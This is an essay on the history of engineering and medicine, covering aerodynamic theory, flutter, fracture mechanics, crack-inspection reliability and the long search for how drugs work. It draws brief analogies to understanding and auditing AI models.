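Prandtl (1904), in *Motion of Fluids with Very Little Viscosity*, tested this in a tank of water containing shiny mineral scales that made the flow visible. The water broke away behind a plain cylinder and formed vortices. He then sucked a little water through a slot in the cylinder, which removed the boundary layer on that side, and the flow followed the surface as far as the slot. This is stronger evidence that the boundary layer causes the flow to break away than a theory that merely fits the observations.

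In 1914, Prandtl's assistant Albert Betz tested the theory of circulation. He calculated the pressures over one of Joukowski's wing shapes, then measured them on a hollow metal model in a wind tunnel. According to Prandtl, the calculated and measured pressures agreed well, though the real circulation was always slightly lower than calculated, which he attributed to friction.

### From an endless wing to a real one

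Betz's model reached from wall to wall of the tunnel, so it behaved like a wing without ends. An aircraft's wing has tips, and air flows around them from the high pressure below to the low pressure above. Each tip leaves a vortex trailing behind it. Between the vortices the air moves downwards, so the wing in effect flies through sinking air. This tilts the lift slightly backwards, and the backward part is a drag, called induced drag, that exists even without friction.

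Prandtl's lifting-line theory, published in 1918 and 1919, replaces the wing with a line of circulation and adds up the effects of all the vortices that trail from it. The result is:

C_Di = C_L² / (π · e · AR)

C_Di is the induced drag coefficient, defined in the same way as the lift coefficient C_L. AR is the aspect ratio, the square of the span divided by the wing's area, so a long, narrow wing has a high aspect ratio. The factor e depends on how the lift is distributed along the span. It equals 1 in the best case, where the lift falls towards the tips in the shape of half an ellipse, and is lower for other distributions.

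A wing with an area of 24 square metres, a span of 12 metres, a C_L of 0.5 and e = 1 has an aspect ratio of 6, so its C_Di is 0.25 / (π × 6), or 0.0133. Increasing the span to 17 metres while keeping the same area raises the aspect ratio to 12 and lowers C_Di to 0.0066. At 40 metres per second, the induced drag falls from about 306 newtons to 153. The designer can then compare that saving with the added weight of the longer wing without building either one.

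The theory of tip vortices also explained why many early machines could fly close to the ground but not climb away from it. The ground limits the downward flow and so reduces the drag. As Prandtl points out, weak engines could overcome the smaller drag near the ground but not the full drag higher up.

Lifting-line theory meets the definition of a predictive theory, and it came only about ten years after deployment. It came this quickly partly because Kutta, Joukowski and Prandtl could draw on a century and a half of mathematics. The equations for frictionless flow date from the eighteenth century, and the equations that include friction date from 1822 and 1845. Scientists had no comparable mathematics for heat when Newcomen built his engine.

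### Why British experts rejected the theory

British researchers had a rival account of lift, based on Lord Rayleigh's calculations for a flat plate held at an angle to a stream. In this account, the air separates from the wing at both edges, leaving a wake between the two separated streams. Rayleigh's formula gives far too little lift. For a plate tilted at 4.6 degrees, it predicts a lift coefficient of about 0.12, less than a quarter of Kutta's 0.5.

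David Bloor, a sociologist of science at the University of Edinburgh, recounts the dispute in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*. Ignorance alone does not explain it. The British knew of the German work but found it unattractive and unhelpful, according to *Rival Theories of Aerofoil, 1904–26*, a summary of Bloor's research project from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. The war did cut them off from the newest German results until after 1918.

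The leading British theorists' main objection to the circulation theory of lift was Kelvin's theorem, which implies that frictionless air cannot begin to circulate. The theory assumed that air had no friction and yet circulated, which looked to them like a contradiction. Most of them had trained in mathematics at Cambridge, and they wanted to derive lift from the full equations for a fluid with friction, as real air is. At a congress in London in 1923, Leonard Bairstow, one of the most prominent, said that lift and drag should follow from those equations "by mathematical argument and without recourse to experiment" (reproduced from Bloor's book in Johnson 2012, *The Enigma of Aerofoil 3*). Nobody could solve the equations for a wing, so Bairstow could not derive lift and drag this way.

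Prandtl's group set itself an easier task. According to Flying magazine's account of Bloor's book, the British wanted a theory that covered every angle of attack, including those at which a wing stalls, while Prandtl concentrated on the small angles at which aircraft normally fly. Many of the Germans came from technical colleges, where a good approximation was a respectable result.

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester had conceived the basics of the theory in the 1890s and later sat on the government's Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. Starr, in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, a review of Bloor's book, says that Lanchester wrote obscurely, gave no calculations, made no headway on the committee and soon resigned.

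British opinion changed in the mid-1920s. In 1925 Richard Southwell told the Royal Aeronautical Society that "we have next to no idea" why a wing lifts. He was right in the Cambridge sense, since nobody had derived lift from the full equations, but Prandtl had answered the question well enough for designers several years earlier. Hermann Glauert, who worked at the government research establishment at Farnborough and closely followed German research, published a textbook on Prandtl's theory in 1926 (Ackroyd and Riley, 2011, *Hermann Glauert FRS, FRAeS (1892-1934)*). The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science dates British acceptance of the theory to about the same year.

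The delay probably made some aircraft worse. According to Starr, designers outside Germany kept using thin, hollowed wings during the war, although these were structurally and aerodynamically inefficient. Factories still built tens of thousands of working aircraft.

The idea of the boundary layer also spread slowly, even though nobody organised any opposition to it. According to Physics Today, almost no one outside Göttingen noticed the 1904 talk for several years. A standard British textbook gave the idea one paragraph in 1924 and a whole section in 1932. Industry first made serious use of it in the late 1920s, when designers began to calculate the friction on aircraft and airships.

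It took about 20 years for Joukowski's proof to be accepted in Britain, and more than 20 for industry to use Prandtl's talk. Counting only the years until the first correct publication leaves out this delay. If an interpretability researcher published the right account of how language models work, developers might still take years to recognise it and build tools on it.

### Flutter

An aircraft may break up in the air even if its designer can calculate its lift. A wing can both bend up and down and twist. If it twists at the right moment in each bend, the air pushes it further in the direction it is already moving. These movements die away below a certain speed but grow above it, sometimes until the wing or tail comes off. Engineers call this flutter.

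In 1916, Bairstow and his colleague Arthur Fage published an early analysis of twisting vibrations in an aeroplane's tail. Work on wing vibrations began later, and Frazer (1929), in *Aeroplane Wing Flutter*, traces it to a paper that A. G. von Baumhauer and C. Koning presented at the 1923 congress where Bairstow spoke.

Theodore Theodorsen of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American research agency that became NASA, developed a general method for analyzing flutter. His 1935 report, *General Theory of Aerodynamic Instability and the Mechanism of Flutter*, considers three motions: the wing rising and falling, the wing twisting, and the aileron (a hinged flap at the rear of the wing) swinging. He showed that the air would damp any one of these alone, so flutter needs at least two together.

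Theodorsen looked for the speed at which the oscillation neither grows nor dies away, because that is the speed at which flutter starts. This meant he did not have to follow the oscillation as it grew. He also left out friction inside the structure. Because that friction resists flutter, leaving it out makes the calculated speed err on the safe side. An engineer could calculate a wing's flutter speed by a fixed routine from its dimensions, weights and natural frequencies.

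His method derived the air forces by assuming that the flow was frictionless and, following Kutta, that it left the wing's rear edge smoothly. The British had resisted both assumptions. The theory of flutter therefore needed the theory of lift, but it came 16 years after Prandtl's lifting-line papers.

Dating a predictive theory of flutter to 1935 is generous. In his report that year, Theodorsen left the effects of wing tips and flexible wings to others, and in 1938 *The Mechanical Aspect of Flutter* still judged that knowledge fell short of designers' everyday needs. Perry (2019), in *Theodorsen's and Garrick's Computational Aeroelasticity, Revisited*, recomputed the numerical results in Theodorsen's report and its two successors and found errors in some.

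### Flying qualities

Before engineers could do the calculations, they also had to decide how an aircraft should handle. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian, tells the story in *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?*, published in Invention & Technology. A stable aircraft returns to its course after a gust even if the pilot lets go of the stick. The Wrights' 1903 machine was unstable, so they flew it with constant corrections, much as a cyclist rides a bicycle.

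In 1911, two years after aircraft were first deployed, G. H. Bryan published a rigorous mathematical analysis of how an aeroplane responds to a disturbance, but it was too advanced for most designers to use. Wind-tunnel tests in Britain in 1912–13 and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1915–16 measured how stable particular designs were. Neither the theory nor the tests could establish how stable an aircraft should be. Thousands of pilots learned to fly on the Curtiss Jenny, which was unstable. In 1921, after two years of flight tests, two NACA researchers concluded that pilots generally could not tell a stable aircraft from an unstable one.

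Opinion on stability shifted as flights grew longer, landings became faster, and pilots had to fly in cloud and operate radios. By 1935 engineers thought it obvious that aircraft needed some stability, though they still could not quantify how much.

NACA obtained the numbers by putting instruments on aircraft and comparing the measurements with pilots' opinions of the aircraft. By 1941 it had fully tested 16 aircraft of various types. Gilruth's *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* turned the results into limits for designers to meet. In a turn, for example, the pilot of a light, manoeuvrable aircraft should need less than 6 pounds of pull on the stick for each additional g, where 1 g is the force of normal gravity. For heavy bombers and transports, the limit was 50 pounds. In any aircraft, the pilot should have to pull with at least 30 pounds of force to reach the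 greatest load the structure was built to bear, so that he could not overload it by accident.

After a disturbance, an aircraft may slowly speed up and slow down as it sinks and climbs. Theorists could calculate this oscillation, but the tests showed no connection between it and how well pilots could fly, so Gilruth set no requirement for it.

Vincenti (1990), in *What engineers know and how they know it*, dates the development of American flying-quality specifications to 1918–1943. By the end of that period, the armed services had written limits on flying qualities into their requirements for new aircraft.

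Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare AI to early aviation. They argue that designers worked by trial and error, and made up for instability with brute force, until aerodynamic theory made flight a predictable discipline. They cite Vincenti, but his history supports only part of this. The theory of stability predated most of the unstable aircraft, and some pilots preferred machines with little stability. In 1920, engineers lacked an agreed standard for stability, which they could get only from pilots' experience.

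### Drag near the speed of sound

Prandtl's theory treats air as incompressible, which is nearly true at low speeds. In his 1921 report he wrote that the flow keeps roughly the same character until close to the speed of sound, then changes entirely above it. He added that engineers had already observed some effect of compression on propeller blades, which move faster than the aircraft. The problem became urgent for whole aircraft when jet fighters entered service in 1944. Engineers knew that shock waves formed on the wings and drag rose steeply, but they could not reliably design an aircraft to avoid much of the rise.

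In 1952 Richard Whitcomb of NACA reported a simple rule, now called the area rule, that he had found with the help of a new wind tunnel. The extra drag on an aircraft near the speed of sound depends mainly on how its total cross-section, wings and body together, changes from nose to tail. The wings add a sudden bulge to that total, so narrowing the body where they join it smooths the change and reduces the drag. Whitcomb reported the rule eight years after the first jet fighters and 43 years after the aircraft of 1909.

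### What engineers used in place of theory

For most of these years engineers relied on measurement. They could test how a shape behaved in a wind tunnel without being able to explain it, and test pilots could find faults that no one had predicted. Both methods were slow. For example, W. F. Durand and E. P. Lesley spent 1916 to 1926 on propeller tests alone. Physics Today describes wind tunnel data from before the late 1920s as notoriously inaccurate. The data also usually gave only the total drag, so designers could not easily tell how much of it came from friction.

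British researchers and Prandtl's group at Göttingen both had wind tunnels, but Prandtl's group also had a theory whose detailed predictions it could check in them. Before the war, his colleague Georg Fuhrmann calculated the pressures over several airship shapes and then measured them on models. The figures agreed so well, except near the tail, that the group went on to look for other links between theory and practice.

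Measurement is still necessary because some things remain hard to calculate. Computers can now approximate the flow around a complete aircraft, but as of 2005 nobody had found a general solution to the full equations of fluid motion. It is still hard to calculate, for example, where smooth flow in the boundary layer becomes turbulent, which has a large effect on friction. A common method calculates how fast small ripples in the layer grow and assumes that turbulence begins once they have grown about 8,000-fold. The growth calculation is based on theory, but the threshold comes from experiments and changes with the conditions.

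Aerospace America reports that experts still debate precisely how lift works. Scientific American distinguishes a mathematical account of lift from non-technical explanations, and most of the confusion concerns the non-technical ones. Engineers can accurately calculate the lift of an ordinary wing without agreeing on how best to describe its cause.

### Dates for aircraft

The table leaves out reliable inspection because the most important hidden faults in aircraft were cracks in the metal, which a theory of airflow cannot help find. Such cracks destroyed two Comet airliners in 1954. Lags are counted from 1909, except for drag near the speed of sound, where they are counted from 1944.

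| Problem | First explanation | Predictive theory | Required practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift and induced drag | 1902–06 (Kutta and Joukowski): 3 to 7 years before deployment | 1918–19 (Prandtl): about 10 years | Not scored |
| Flutter | 1916 (Bairstow and Fage): 7 years | 1935 (Theodorsen): 26 years | Not scored |
| Flying qualities | 1911 (Bryan): 2 years | 1941 (Gilruth): 32 years | 1943 (US military specifications): 34 years |
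| Drag near the speed of sound | Before deployment (shock waves) | 1952 (Whitcomb's area rule): 8 years | Not scored |
| Onset of turbulence | Not scored | Not by 2026 without thresholds from experiment: more than 115 years | Not scored |

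## Fracture mechanics and the inspection of cracks

An engineer who can calculate an aircraft's lift and flutter speed still does not know whether its wing has a crack. Fracture mechanics, the science of how cracks spread, lets him calculate how large a crack the wing can survive. To use that calculation, he also needs an inspection that finds smaller cracks at a known rate. Fracture mechanics began in 1921 with experiments on glass, but engineers could not apply it to metal structures until the 1950s. The US Air Force did not measure how often its ordinary inspectors found cracks until the 1970s, more than a century after builders began using steel, and the inspectors did far worse than it had assumed.

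### Steel that broke like glass

Builders took up steel in the 1860s, when the Bessemer process made it available in bulk. *The past, present, and future of fracture mechanics* (Cotterell, 2002) explains that structural steel stretches before it breaks when warm, but can snap like glass below a certain temperature, which was around 20°C for the steels of the time. In 1861 the journal *The Engineer* had already called the effect of blows and frost on iron one of the most important subjects for engineers to investigate. The earliest recorded brittle failure of a steel structure was in 1898, when a 75-metre-high water standpipe broke on Long Island.

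Riveted structures rarely failed completely, because a crack that started in one plate usually stopped at that plate's edge. Welding, which came into use for large structures just before the Second World War, joined the plates into one continuous piece of metal, so a crack could run through all of it. Welding also left stresses high enough to make the steel yield, a strip of more brittle metal beside each weld, and small defects that acted as cracks. A welded bridge at Hasselt in Belgium fractured in 1938. In January 1943 the new American tanker Schenectady broke in two at the dock.

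Published counts of the wartime fractures disagree, partly because they cover different ships. Cotterell counts only Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ship. He reports 145 failures in which the ship was lost or dangerously weakened, and another 694 ships with major fractures that needed immediate repair. Erdogan (2000), in *Fracture mechanics*, also includes tankers. He counts more than 1,200 ships with brittle fractures of the hull, of which 233 were lost to service and 16 broke in half. His total may be larger because it covers a larger fleet. But he also says there were over 4,000 Liberty ships, when American yards built only about 2,700, so his figures need some caution.

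### Griffith's energy balance

By 1943 the basic explanation was 22 years old. A. A. Griffith, an engineer at the British government's aircraft research establishment at Farnborough, had wanted to know why scratches weaken metal parts. According to the standard theory, a part breaks when the stress at some point in it exceeds a limit. Griffith calculated that a scratch could raise the stress to between two and six times its normal level. Tests had shown that, on a shaft an inch thick, a scratch a hundredth of an inch deep did more harm than one of the same shape that was a hundred times shallower. Under the standard theory it should have done no more harm, because the calculated stress depended on a scratch's shape and not on its size.

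Griffith turned from stress to energy. A stretched plate stores energy, as a stretched spring does, and a crack releases some of it. But making a crack also takes energy, because it creates new surface. Suppose a plate under a stress σ contains a crack of length 2a. For each unit of the plate's thickness, the crack has released energy of πσ²a²/E, where E measures the stiffness of the material. Creating its two faces took 4γa, where γ is the energy needed for each unit of new surface. If the crack doubles in length, the cost doubles but the energy released quadruples. A short crack therefore stays as it is, while a long one can keep growing without any further increase in the load. The plate breaks when the next small extension releases as much energy as it costs:

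σ = √(2Eγ / πa)

So a crack four times as long halves the stress that the plate can bear.

Griffith tested the formula on glass tubes and bulbs. He made cracks of various sizes in the glass and raised the pressure inside until it burst, and the results agreed with the formula. The theory also explained why ordinary glass is so weak. Griffith estimated that flawless glass could bear about 2,000 megapascals (MPa), but ordinary glass broke at 170 MPa. He concluded that it must contain flaws about five thousandths of a millimetre in size. Nobody could see them, because their sides were only about a tenth of a wavelength of light apart. In 1935 two researchers studying thin metal films accidentally found the first direct evidence of such flaws.

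Karl Wieghardt had come close to an explanation in 1907. He calculated that any load produces infinite stress at the tip of a perfectly sharp crack, so the standard theory implied that a cracked object should break at the lightest touch. He suggested that fracture depends on the stress over a small region instead of at a single point, but he did not find the role of the crack's length. His paper remained almost unknown for most of the century, and Griffith published the first explanation in 1921.

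### Why engineers ignored him for 30 years

Griffith's theory didn't work for steel. Breaking steel takes far more energy than creating the new surface, because the metal around the tip of the crack stretches permanently before it breaks. For ordinary steel near 0°C, Cotterell puts this extra energy at roughly 2,000 times the surface energy. Since strength varies with the square root of the energy, Griffith's formula would underestimate the strength of a steel plate by a factor of about 45. His mathematics also assumed that material springs back after stretching, which metal at a crack tip does not do.

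Engineers therefore had a better reason to neglect Griffith than British experts had to reject the theory of lift, but their training and methods also contributed to the neglect. They tested metal specimens too similar in size for them to notice that larger pieces broke at lower stresses. The ships' investigators mostly treated fracture as a problem for metallurgists. As a student in the early 1950s, Cotterell learned five theories of strength without any real explanation of them. When he presented a paper at an Australian conference in the 1960s, one metallurgist's main criticism was that Cotterell was not a metallurgist.

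The metallurgists solved much of the ship problem. They measured the temperature at which each steel became brittle, and steelmakers developed steels that stayed tough at lower temperatures. In 1956 Alan Wells published the first results from a test that realistically reproduced a welded structure. He cut a fine slot where two inch-thick plates were to meet, welded them, chilled them with dry ice and pulled them apart in a 600-ton machine. Shipbuilders could use better steel without being able to calculate how long a crack could get before the steel broke, just as steamboat owners had fitted the "doctor" pump without knowing why boilers burst.

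### Irwin's stress intensity factor

George Irwin worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory. AFGROW's *Background of Stress Intensity Factors*, part of a handbook on designing for damage, points out that the Navy had an obvious interest in why the plates of Liberty ships had broken. In 1948 Irwin proposed keeping Griffith's energy balance but adding the energy that goes into permanently deforming the metal. Egon Orowan, whose X-ray measurements had shown how deep the deformation went, independently proposed the same thing.

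Irwin then made the theory practical. If the deformed region is much smaller than the crack, he reasoned, the rest of the metal still behaves like a spring, and the ordinary equations apply to it. In 1957 he pointed out that these equations give the same pattern of stress near the tip of every crack that the load is pulling open. At a small distance r from the tip, the stress is K/√(2πr), multiplied by a factor that depends only on direction. All the effects of the load, the crack's length and the part's shape are contained in the one number K, the stress intensity factor. For a crack of length 2a in a wide plate:

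K = σ√(πa)

The plate breaks when K reaches a limit called the toughness, which engineers can measure on a sample of the metal. Suppose the toughness is 50 MPa√m and the stress is 200 MPa. The plate then breaks when the crack's half-length a reaches (50/200)²/π metres, or about 20 millimetres. Half the toughness would reduce this length to about 5 millimetres, because the length is proportional to the square of the toughness. A stronger metal can therefore be more dangerous if it is less tough, since designers will load it more heavily and it will break from a shorter crack.

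Irwin's method meets the definition of a predictive theory, because a designer can use it to calculate the fatal crack length before building anything. But it worked best for hard, strong steels such as those in rocket motor cases. The milder steels used in ships often deformed too much around the crack for the elastic equations to hold. So if we count from the welded ships, 1957 is too early a date for the predictive theory.

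### The Comet and the growth of cracks

One of the first uses of the new theory was to explain the loss of two Comets. The Comet, built by de Havilland in Britain, was the world's first jet airliner and began carrying passengers in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean after 1,286 pressurised flights. The airline withdrew its Comets the next day and returned them to service on 23 March after modifications. On 8 April another broke up near Naples.

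Investigators then took a Comet that had already made 1,230 flights, submerged it in water, and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to simulate more flights. After another 1,830 cycles, the cabin burst from a crack that began at the corner of a window. The wreckage of the first aircraft lost also showed fatigue, in which repeated loading makes a crack grow a little at a time. The tested aircraft had lasted more than twice as many flights as the lost one, counting the simulated ones, although the design was the same. This suggested that a fixed safe number of flights was hard to set, though the test did not imitate service perfectly because it included occasional overloads.

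Irwin's K gave the length at which a crack becomes fatal, but not how long it takes to reach that length. Paul Paris, an American engineer, connected the two in 1961. He and his colleagues proposed that the growth of a crack in each cycle of loading depends on how much K changes during the cycle. The form that engineers came to use is:

da/dN = C · (ΔK)^m

Here da/dN is the growth per cycle, ΔK is the change in K, and C and m are constants measured for each metal. For many metals m is about 3.

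Suppose that each flight raises the stress in the example plate from zero to 200 MPa and lowers it again. When the crack becomes four times as long, ΔK doubles, and with m = 3 the crack grows eight times as fast. If the crack takes 9,000 flights to grow from a half-length of 1.25 millimetres to 20 millimetres, at which the plate breaks, it takes about 6,000 flights to reach 5 millimetres and about 3,000 to grow the remaining 15.

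Engineers use this calculation to schedule inspections. *Evaluation of NDE Reliability Characterization* (Berens and Hovey, 1981) sets out the Air Force's procedure. Engineers start with the longest crack that an inspection could have missed, calculate how many flights it would take to become fatal, and schedule the next inspection after half that many. The plate needs inspecting every 4,500 flights if inspectors can be relied on to find every crack with a half-length of 1.25 millimetres or more, but every 1,500 if they can be relied on only at 5 millimetres. The safety of the schedule therefore depends on the length of crack that inspectors could miss, which nobody can calculate from the theory of fracture.

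### The F-111 and the new rules

Until the 1970s the US Air Force relied mainly on an approach it called safe life. It tested a complete aircraft under simulated loads and used the result to limit how long others could fly. The approach assumed that each aircraft left the factory without serious cracks.

In December 1969 an F-111 fighter-bomber lost its left wing during a practice bombing run, and both crew members died. The aircraft had flown relatively few hours. Forney (2006), a former head of the Air Force's inspection research branch, recounts the investigation in his history *Nondestructive Evaluation Technology Initiatives Program II (NTIP II)*. A steel fitting on which the wing pivoted had broken from an inch-long surface flaw. The flaw had been there since manufacture, and factory inspectors had repeatedly missed it. Nobody had inspected the part since, because the rules did not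 require it.

The Air Force tested the strength of the remaining F-111s. Engineers cooled each aircraft to −40°, where the steel was less tough, and applied loads of −2 to +7.33 times normal gravity to the wings. If the fitting survived, any crack in it had to be too small to break it under that load, and the engineers could calculate how long the aircraft could fly before the next test. Over the following 25 years, 11 aircraft failed the test. A proof test like this can rule out dangerous cracks without an inspection, but only for loads that engineers know how to reproduce, and it may break the aircraft.

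For new designs, the Air Force replaced safe life with damage tolerance. By 1974 its rules required designers to assume that critical parts already contained cracks of stated sizes. Designers could assume smaller cracks only if experiments had shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that inspectors would find at least 90 per cent of them. The US Federal Aviation Administration adopted damage-tolerance rules for new civil airliners in 1978.

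The crash also increased funding for inspection research. According to Forney, the Air Force laboratory's annual budget for developing inspection methods rose from about $450,000 in the early 1970s to $1.2 million in 1974. With contributions from other defence programmes, it reached $5.8 million by 1979.

### How to measure an inspection

Most of the inspectors' tools were already decades old. Horace Lester, at a US Army arsenal, pioneered X-ray examination of metal in the early 1920s. Around 1928 Alfred de Forest began work on a method in which iron powder gathers at cracks in magnetised steel. In 1940 Floyd Firestone invented an instrument that detects flaws from ultrasonic echoes, and two years later Robert and Joseph Switzer introduced a fluorescent liquid that seeps into cracks and shows where they are. But for about 30 years nobody systematically measured how many cracks these tools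 missed.

Such a measurement requires a change in thinking, which Rummel and Rathke describe in *Flaw Detection Reliability Assessment and Analysis*. People choosing a tool ask for the smallest flaw it can detect, but anyone relying on it needs to know the largest flaw it will miss. A tool that once found a crack of half a millimetre may still miss one of 20 millimetres in another inspection.

The standard measure is the probability of detection, the chance that an inspection finds an existing fault of a given kind and size. Researchers estimate it by giving inspectors many specimens with cracks of different lengths and plotting the proportion found against length. Rummel and his colleagues introduced this kind of curve in 1971. The curve depends on the tool, the part, the working conditions and the inspectors, so one procedure's curve may not hold for another. Early results are also hard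 to compare with later ones because, as AFGROW notes, methods for analysing the data were still changing.

The Air Force's standard of 90 per cent detection with 95 per cent confidence limits the chance that an inspector passes by luck. Suppose an inspector examines 29 cracks of the same length and finds all of them. If his true detection rate were only 90 per cent, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. That is less than 5 per cent, so the result meets the standard. If he had examined 28 and found them all, the chance would have been about 0.052, just too high to meet the standard. If he misses one crack, he has to examine at least 46 to meet it.

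Passing this test is harder than the figure of 90 per cent suggests. An inspector who finds 98 per cent of such cracks in the long run has only about a 56 per cent chance of finding all 29. The result also applies only to cracks like those in the test, so if the 29 specimens were clean and well lit, it proves little about whether the inspector would find cracks in a dirty joint deep inside a wing.

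False alarms matter as well. NTIAC's *A Technology Assessment of Probability of Detection (POD) for Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (2001) compares an inspector to a wartime radar operator, who had to separate aircraft from background noise. An inspector who counts fainter signals will miss fewer cracks but reject more sound parts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 rivet holes are cracked, and an inspector finds 90 per cent of the cracks but raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of the sound holes. He will report 9 real cracks and about 50 false ones. If every alarm means dismantling part of a wing, the airline may be tempted to ignore some.

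### "Have Cracks, Will Travel"

In a study that *NDE reliability and probability of detection (POD) evolution and paradigm shift* (Singh, 2014) dates to 1974–1978, the Lockheed-Georgia Company measured how well Air Force inspectors found cracks. Its staff took pieces of aircraft structure with real fatigue cracks to 5 depots and 15 air bases, which gave the study its nickname, "Have Cracks, Will Travel". At each site, representative inspectors examined the samples with their usual equipment, much as the teams in Amodei's essay searched a model for a planted fault. The researchers then located and measured every crack to determine exactly which ones each inspector had missed.

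The data covered about 22,000 inspections of 174 cracks. Inspectors examined each crack by two or three methods, and as many as 107 people examined some of them. With so many inspections of the same cracks, the researchers could tell whether a crack was hard to find or an inspector had performed poorly that day.

The results were poor. Forney reports that the smallest cracks inspectors could find even half the time were generally up to ten times too large. Berens and Hovey, who reanalysed the data at the University of Dayton, described the chance p of finding a crack of length a with this curve:

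ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β · ln a

The constants α and β vary with the type of structure and the inspection method. Berens and Hovey treated three sets of results as typical. For one of them, α was −0.65 and β was 0.88, with a in millimetres. By this curve, inspectors found half of the cracks that were about 2 millimetres long, but found 90 per cent only when cracks were 25.4 millimetres long. For the other two sets, the curves reach 90 per cent at about 20 and 30 millimetres.

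In the example plate, a crack 25.4 millimetres long (a half-length of 12.7) would become fatal in about 760 flights, so inspectors would have to return every 380 flights. If they could rely on finding cracks a tenth as long, they would have to return only every 4,500. The detection rate also rises slowly with crack length. On the same curve, it does not reach 95 per cent until a crack is 59 millimetres long, which is longer than the fatal crack in this plate.

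Cracks of the same length could have very different detection rates, so length alone was a poor guide to whether inspectors would find a crack. Rummel and Rathke thought that choosing the wrong method, or controlling it badly, was usually a greater source of unreliability than human error, which people often blamed. They warned that automating a poorly understood inspection would only multiply its mistakes.

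The study also exposed a weakness in the Air Force's standard. Berens and Hovey used the data to simulate many repeat studies, each of which estimated the crack length that met the 90 per cent standard with 95 per cent confidence. The true length for 90 per cent detection was 25.4 millimetres, but half of the simulated studies gave estimates above 71 millimetres and a tenth gave estimates above 380. Most of these errors were on the safe side, but an engineer could not know how large his own error was. Berens and Hovey concluded that a single figure was of limited practical use. They wanted to estimate the chance that a dangerous crack is present and the inspector misses it, which depends on how common long cracks are as well as on the inspector. Their analysis left out false alarms, so it could not establish how many sound parts the inspectors would have rejected.

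Inspections did better when conditions were easier to control. By 1984 the U.S. Air Force had done a similar study of engine parts at two depots and found a smaller shortfall, though inspections with fluorescent liquid did much worse than it had assumed. It increasingly used more sensitive methods on critical parts. A later Air Force bulletin required engineers to validate new inspection procedures for the typical inspectors who would use them.

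### What inspectors still missed

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, lost a large section of its upper fuselage over Hawaii. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. The skin had torn along a row of fasteners where many small fatigue cracks had formed.

Calculations for a single crack can badly underestimate this kind of damage. Suppose rivets stand 25 millimetres apart and each of ten neighbouring holes has a crack a few millimetres long. Each crack might be harmless alone, but once the metal between the holes gives way, they join into one about 250 millimetres long, without growing slowly through the lengths in between. A schedule based on the steady growth of one crack would therefore leave too much time between inspections. Inspectors had to search long rows of rivets for much smaller cracks than the schedule assumed. In 2002 Cotterell still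 called fatigue at many sites poorly understood.

Inspectors can also miss a crack that their inspection should reveal. In July 1989 a disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and fragments cut the hydraulic lines that worked the controls. The aircraft crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 of the 296 people on board by Forney's count. Inspectors had reportedly overlooked the crack at two overhauls. Investigators later reported traces of inspection liquid inside it, so the liquid had probably reached the crack and somebody had failed to see the result.

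Other cracks do not develop the way the schedule assumes. In May 1979 an engine tore away from an American Airlines DC-10 as it took off from Chicago, and 273 people died, including two on the ground. A few weeks earlier, mechanics using an improper procedure had made a crack about ten inches long in the structure that held the engine. Because the crack was long from the start, inspectors had no chance to catch it while it was small.

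By 1996 the Air Force had required damage tolerance for more than 20 years. That year it asked the US National Research Council to study its ageing aircraft. The council's committee listed faults that still needed better detection methods, including cracks hidden under fasteners, small cracks spread over a wide area and cracks in multilayer structures.

### Dates for metal structures

The lags in the table start from about 1865 for structural steel and from 1943 for welded ships. The first Liberty ships sailed slightly earlier, but Erdogan counts them from 1943, which gives the shorter lag. The dates for inspection and required practice come from aircraft, so they show when engineers reached those milestones for some kind of metal structure, not for ships. Measured from the first jet airliner service in 1952, the lag was 22 years for the Air Force's rules and 26 years for the measurement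 of its working inspectors.

| Milestone | Date | Lag from structural steel | Lag from welded ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 1921 (Griffith) | About 56 years | 22 years before deployment |
| Predictive theory of fracture | 1957 (Irwin) | About 92 years | 14 years |
| Predictive theory of crack growth | 1961 (Paris) | About 96 years | 18 years |
| Reliable inspection, on test specimens | 1971 (Rummel and colleagues) | About 106 years | 28 years |
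| Reliable inspection, success rate measured for working inspectors | 1978 ("Have Cracks, Will Travel") | About 113 years | 35 years |
| Required practice, military aircraft | 1974 (US Air Force) | About 109 years | 31 years |
| Required practice, civil airliners | 1978 (US Federal Aviation Administration) | About 113 years | 35 years |

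## Pharmacology and drugs whose action was unknown

Unlike aircraft engineers, doctors work on something nobody designed. They used some of their most important drugs for 20 to 170 years before anyone knew what the drugs acted on, and researchers still cannot explain two of them, ether and lithium. Medicine came to rely instead on randomised trials, which can show that a drug works without explaining how.

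The first explanation of a drug has to identify the molecule in the body that the drug acts on to produce its main effect. A stricter standard would also require explaining how that action makes the patient better, and the lags would be longer.

### Five drugs and the wait for an explanation

In 1785 the English physician William Withering published a book on foxglove, the source of the heart drugs called digitalis. *Ouabain‐induced hypertension in rats* reports that he had used foxglove on 163 patients with dropsy, a swelling often caused by heart failure. Withering thought it worked by making patients pass more urine. *The sodium pump and digitalis drugs* (Askari, 2019) traces the later history. Hans Schatzmann found that digitalis drugs stop cells from pumping sodium out and potassium in. In 1957 Jens Skou discovered the enzyme that does this pumping, and in 1960 he showed that the drugs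 inhibit it. When they partly block the pump, sodium builds up in heart muscle cells, which then retain more calcium and contract harder.

Even 1957 is arguably too early a date for the explanation of digitalis. Askari argues that nobody has settled whether it helps patients by strengthening the heart's contractions. He thinks that at the low doses that seem to work best, it acts mainly through the vagus nerve, which slows the heart.

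Surgeons adopted ether soon after William Morton demonstrated it in Boston in 1846. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton found that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in fat, the less of it is needed. They inferred that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But the relationship is only approximate, and some substances that dissolve in fat are not anaesthetics, as *Inhaled Anesthetics* points out. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb found the same relationship in a firefly protein that contained no fat, according to *Touch, light, wounding*. So the evidence that had supported the fat theory for more than 80 years fitted a protein theory equally well.

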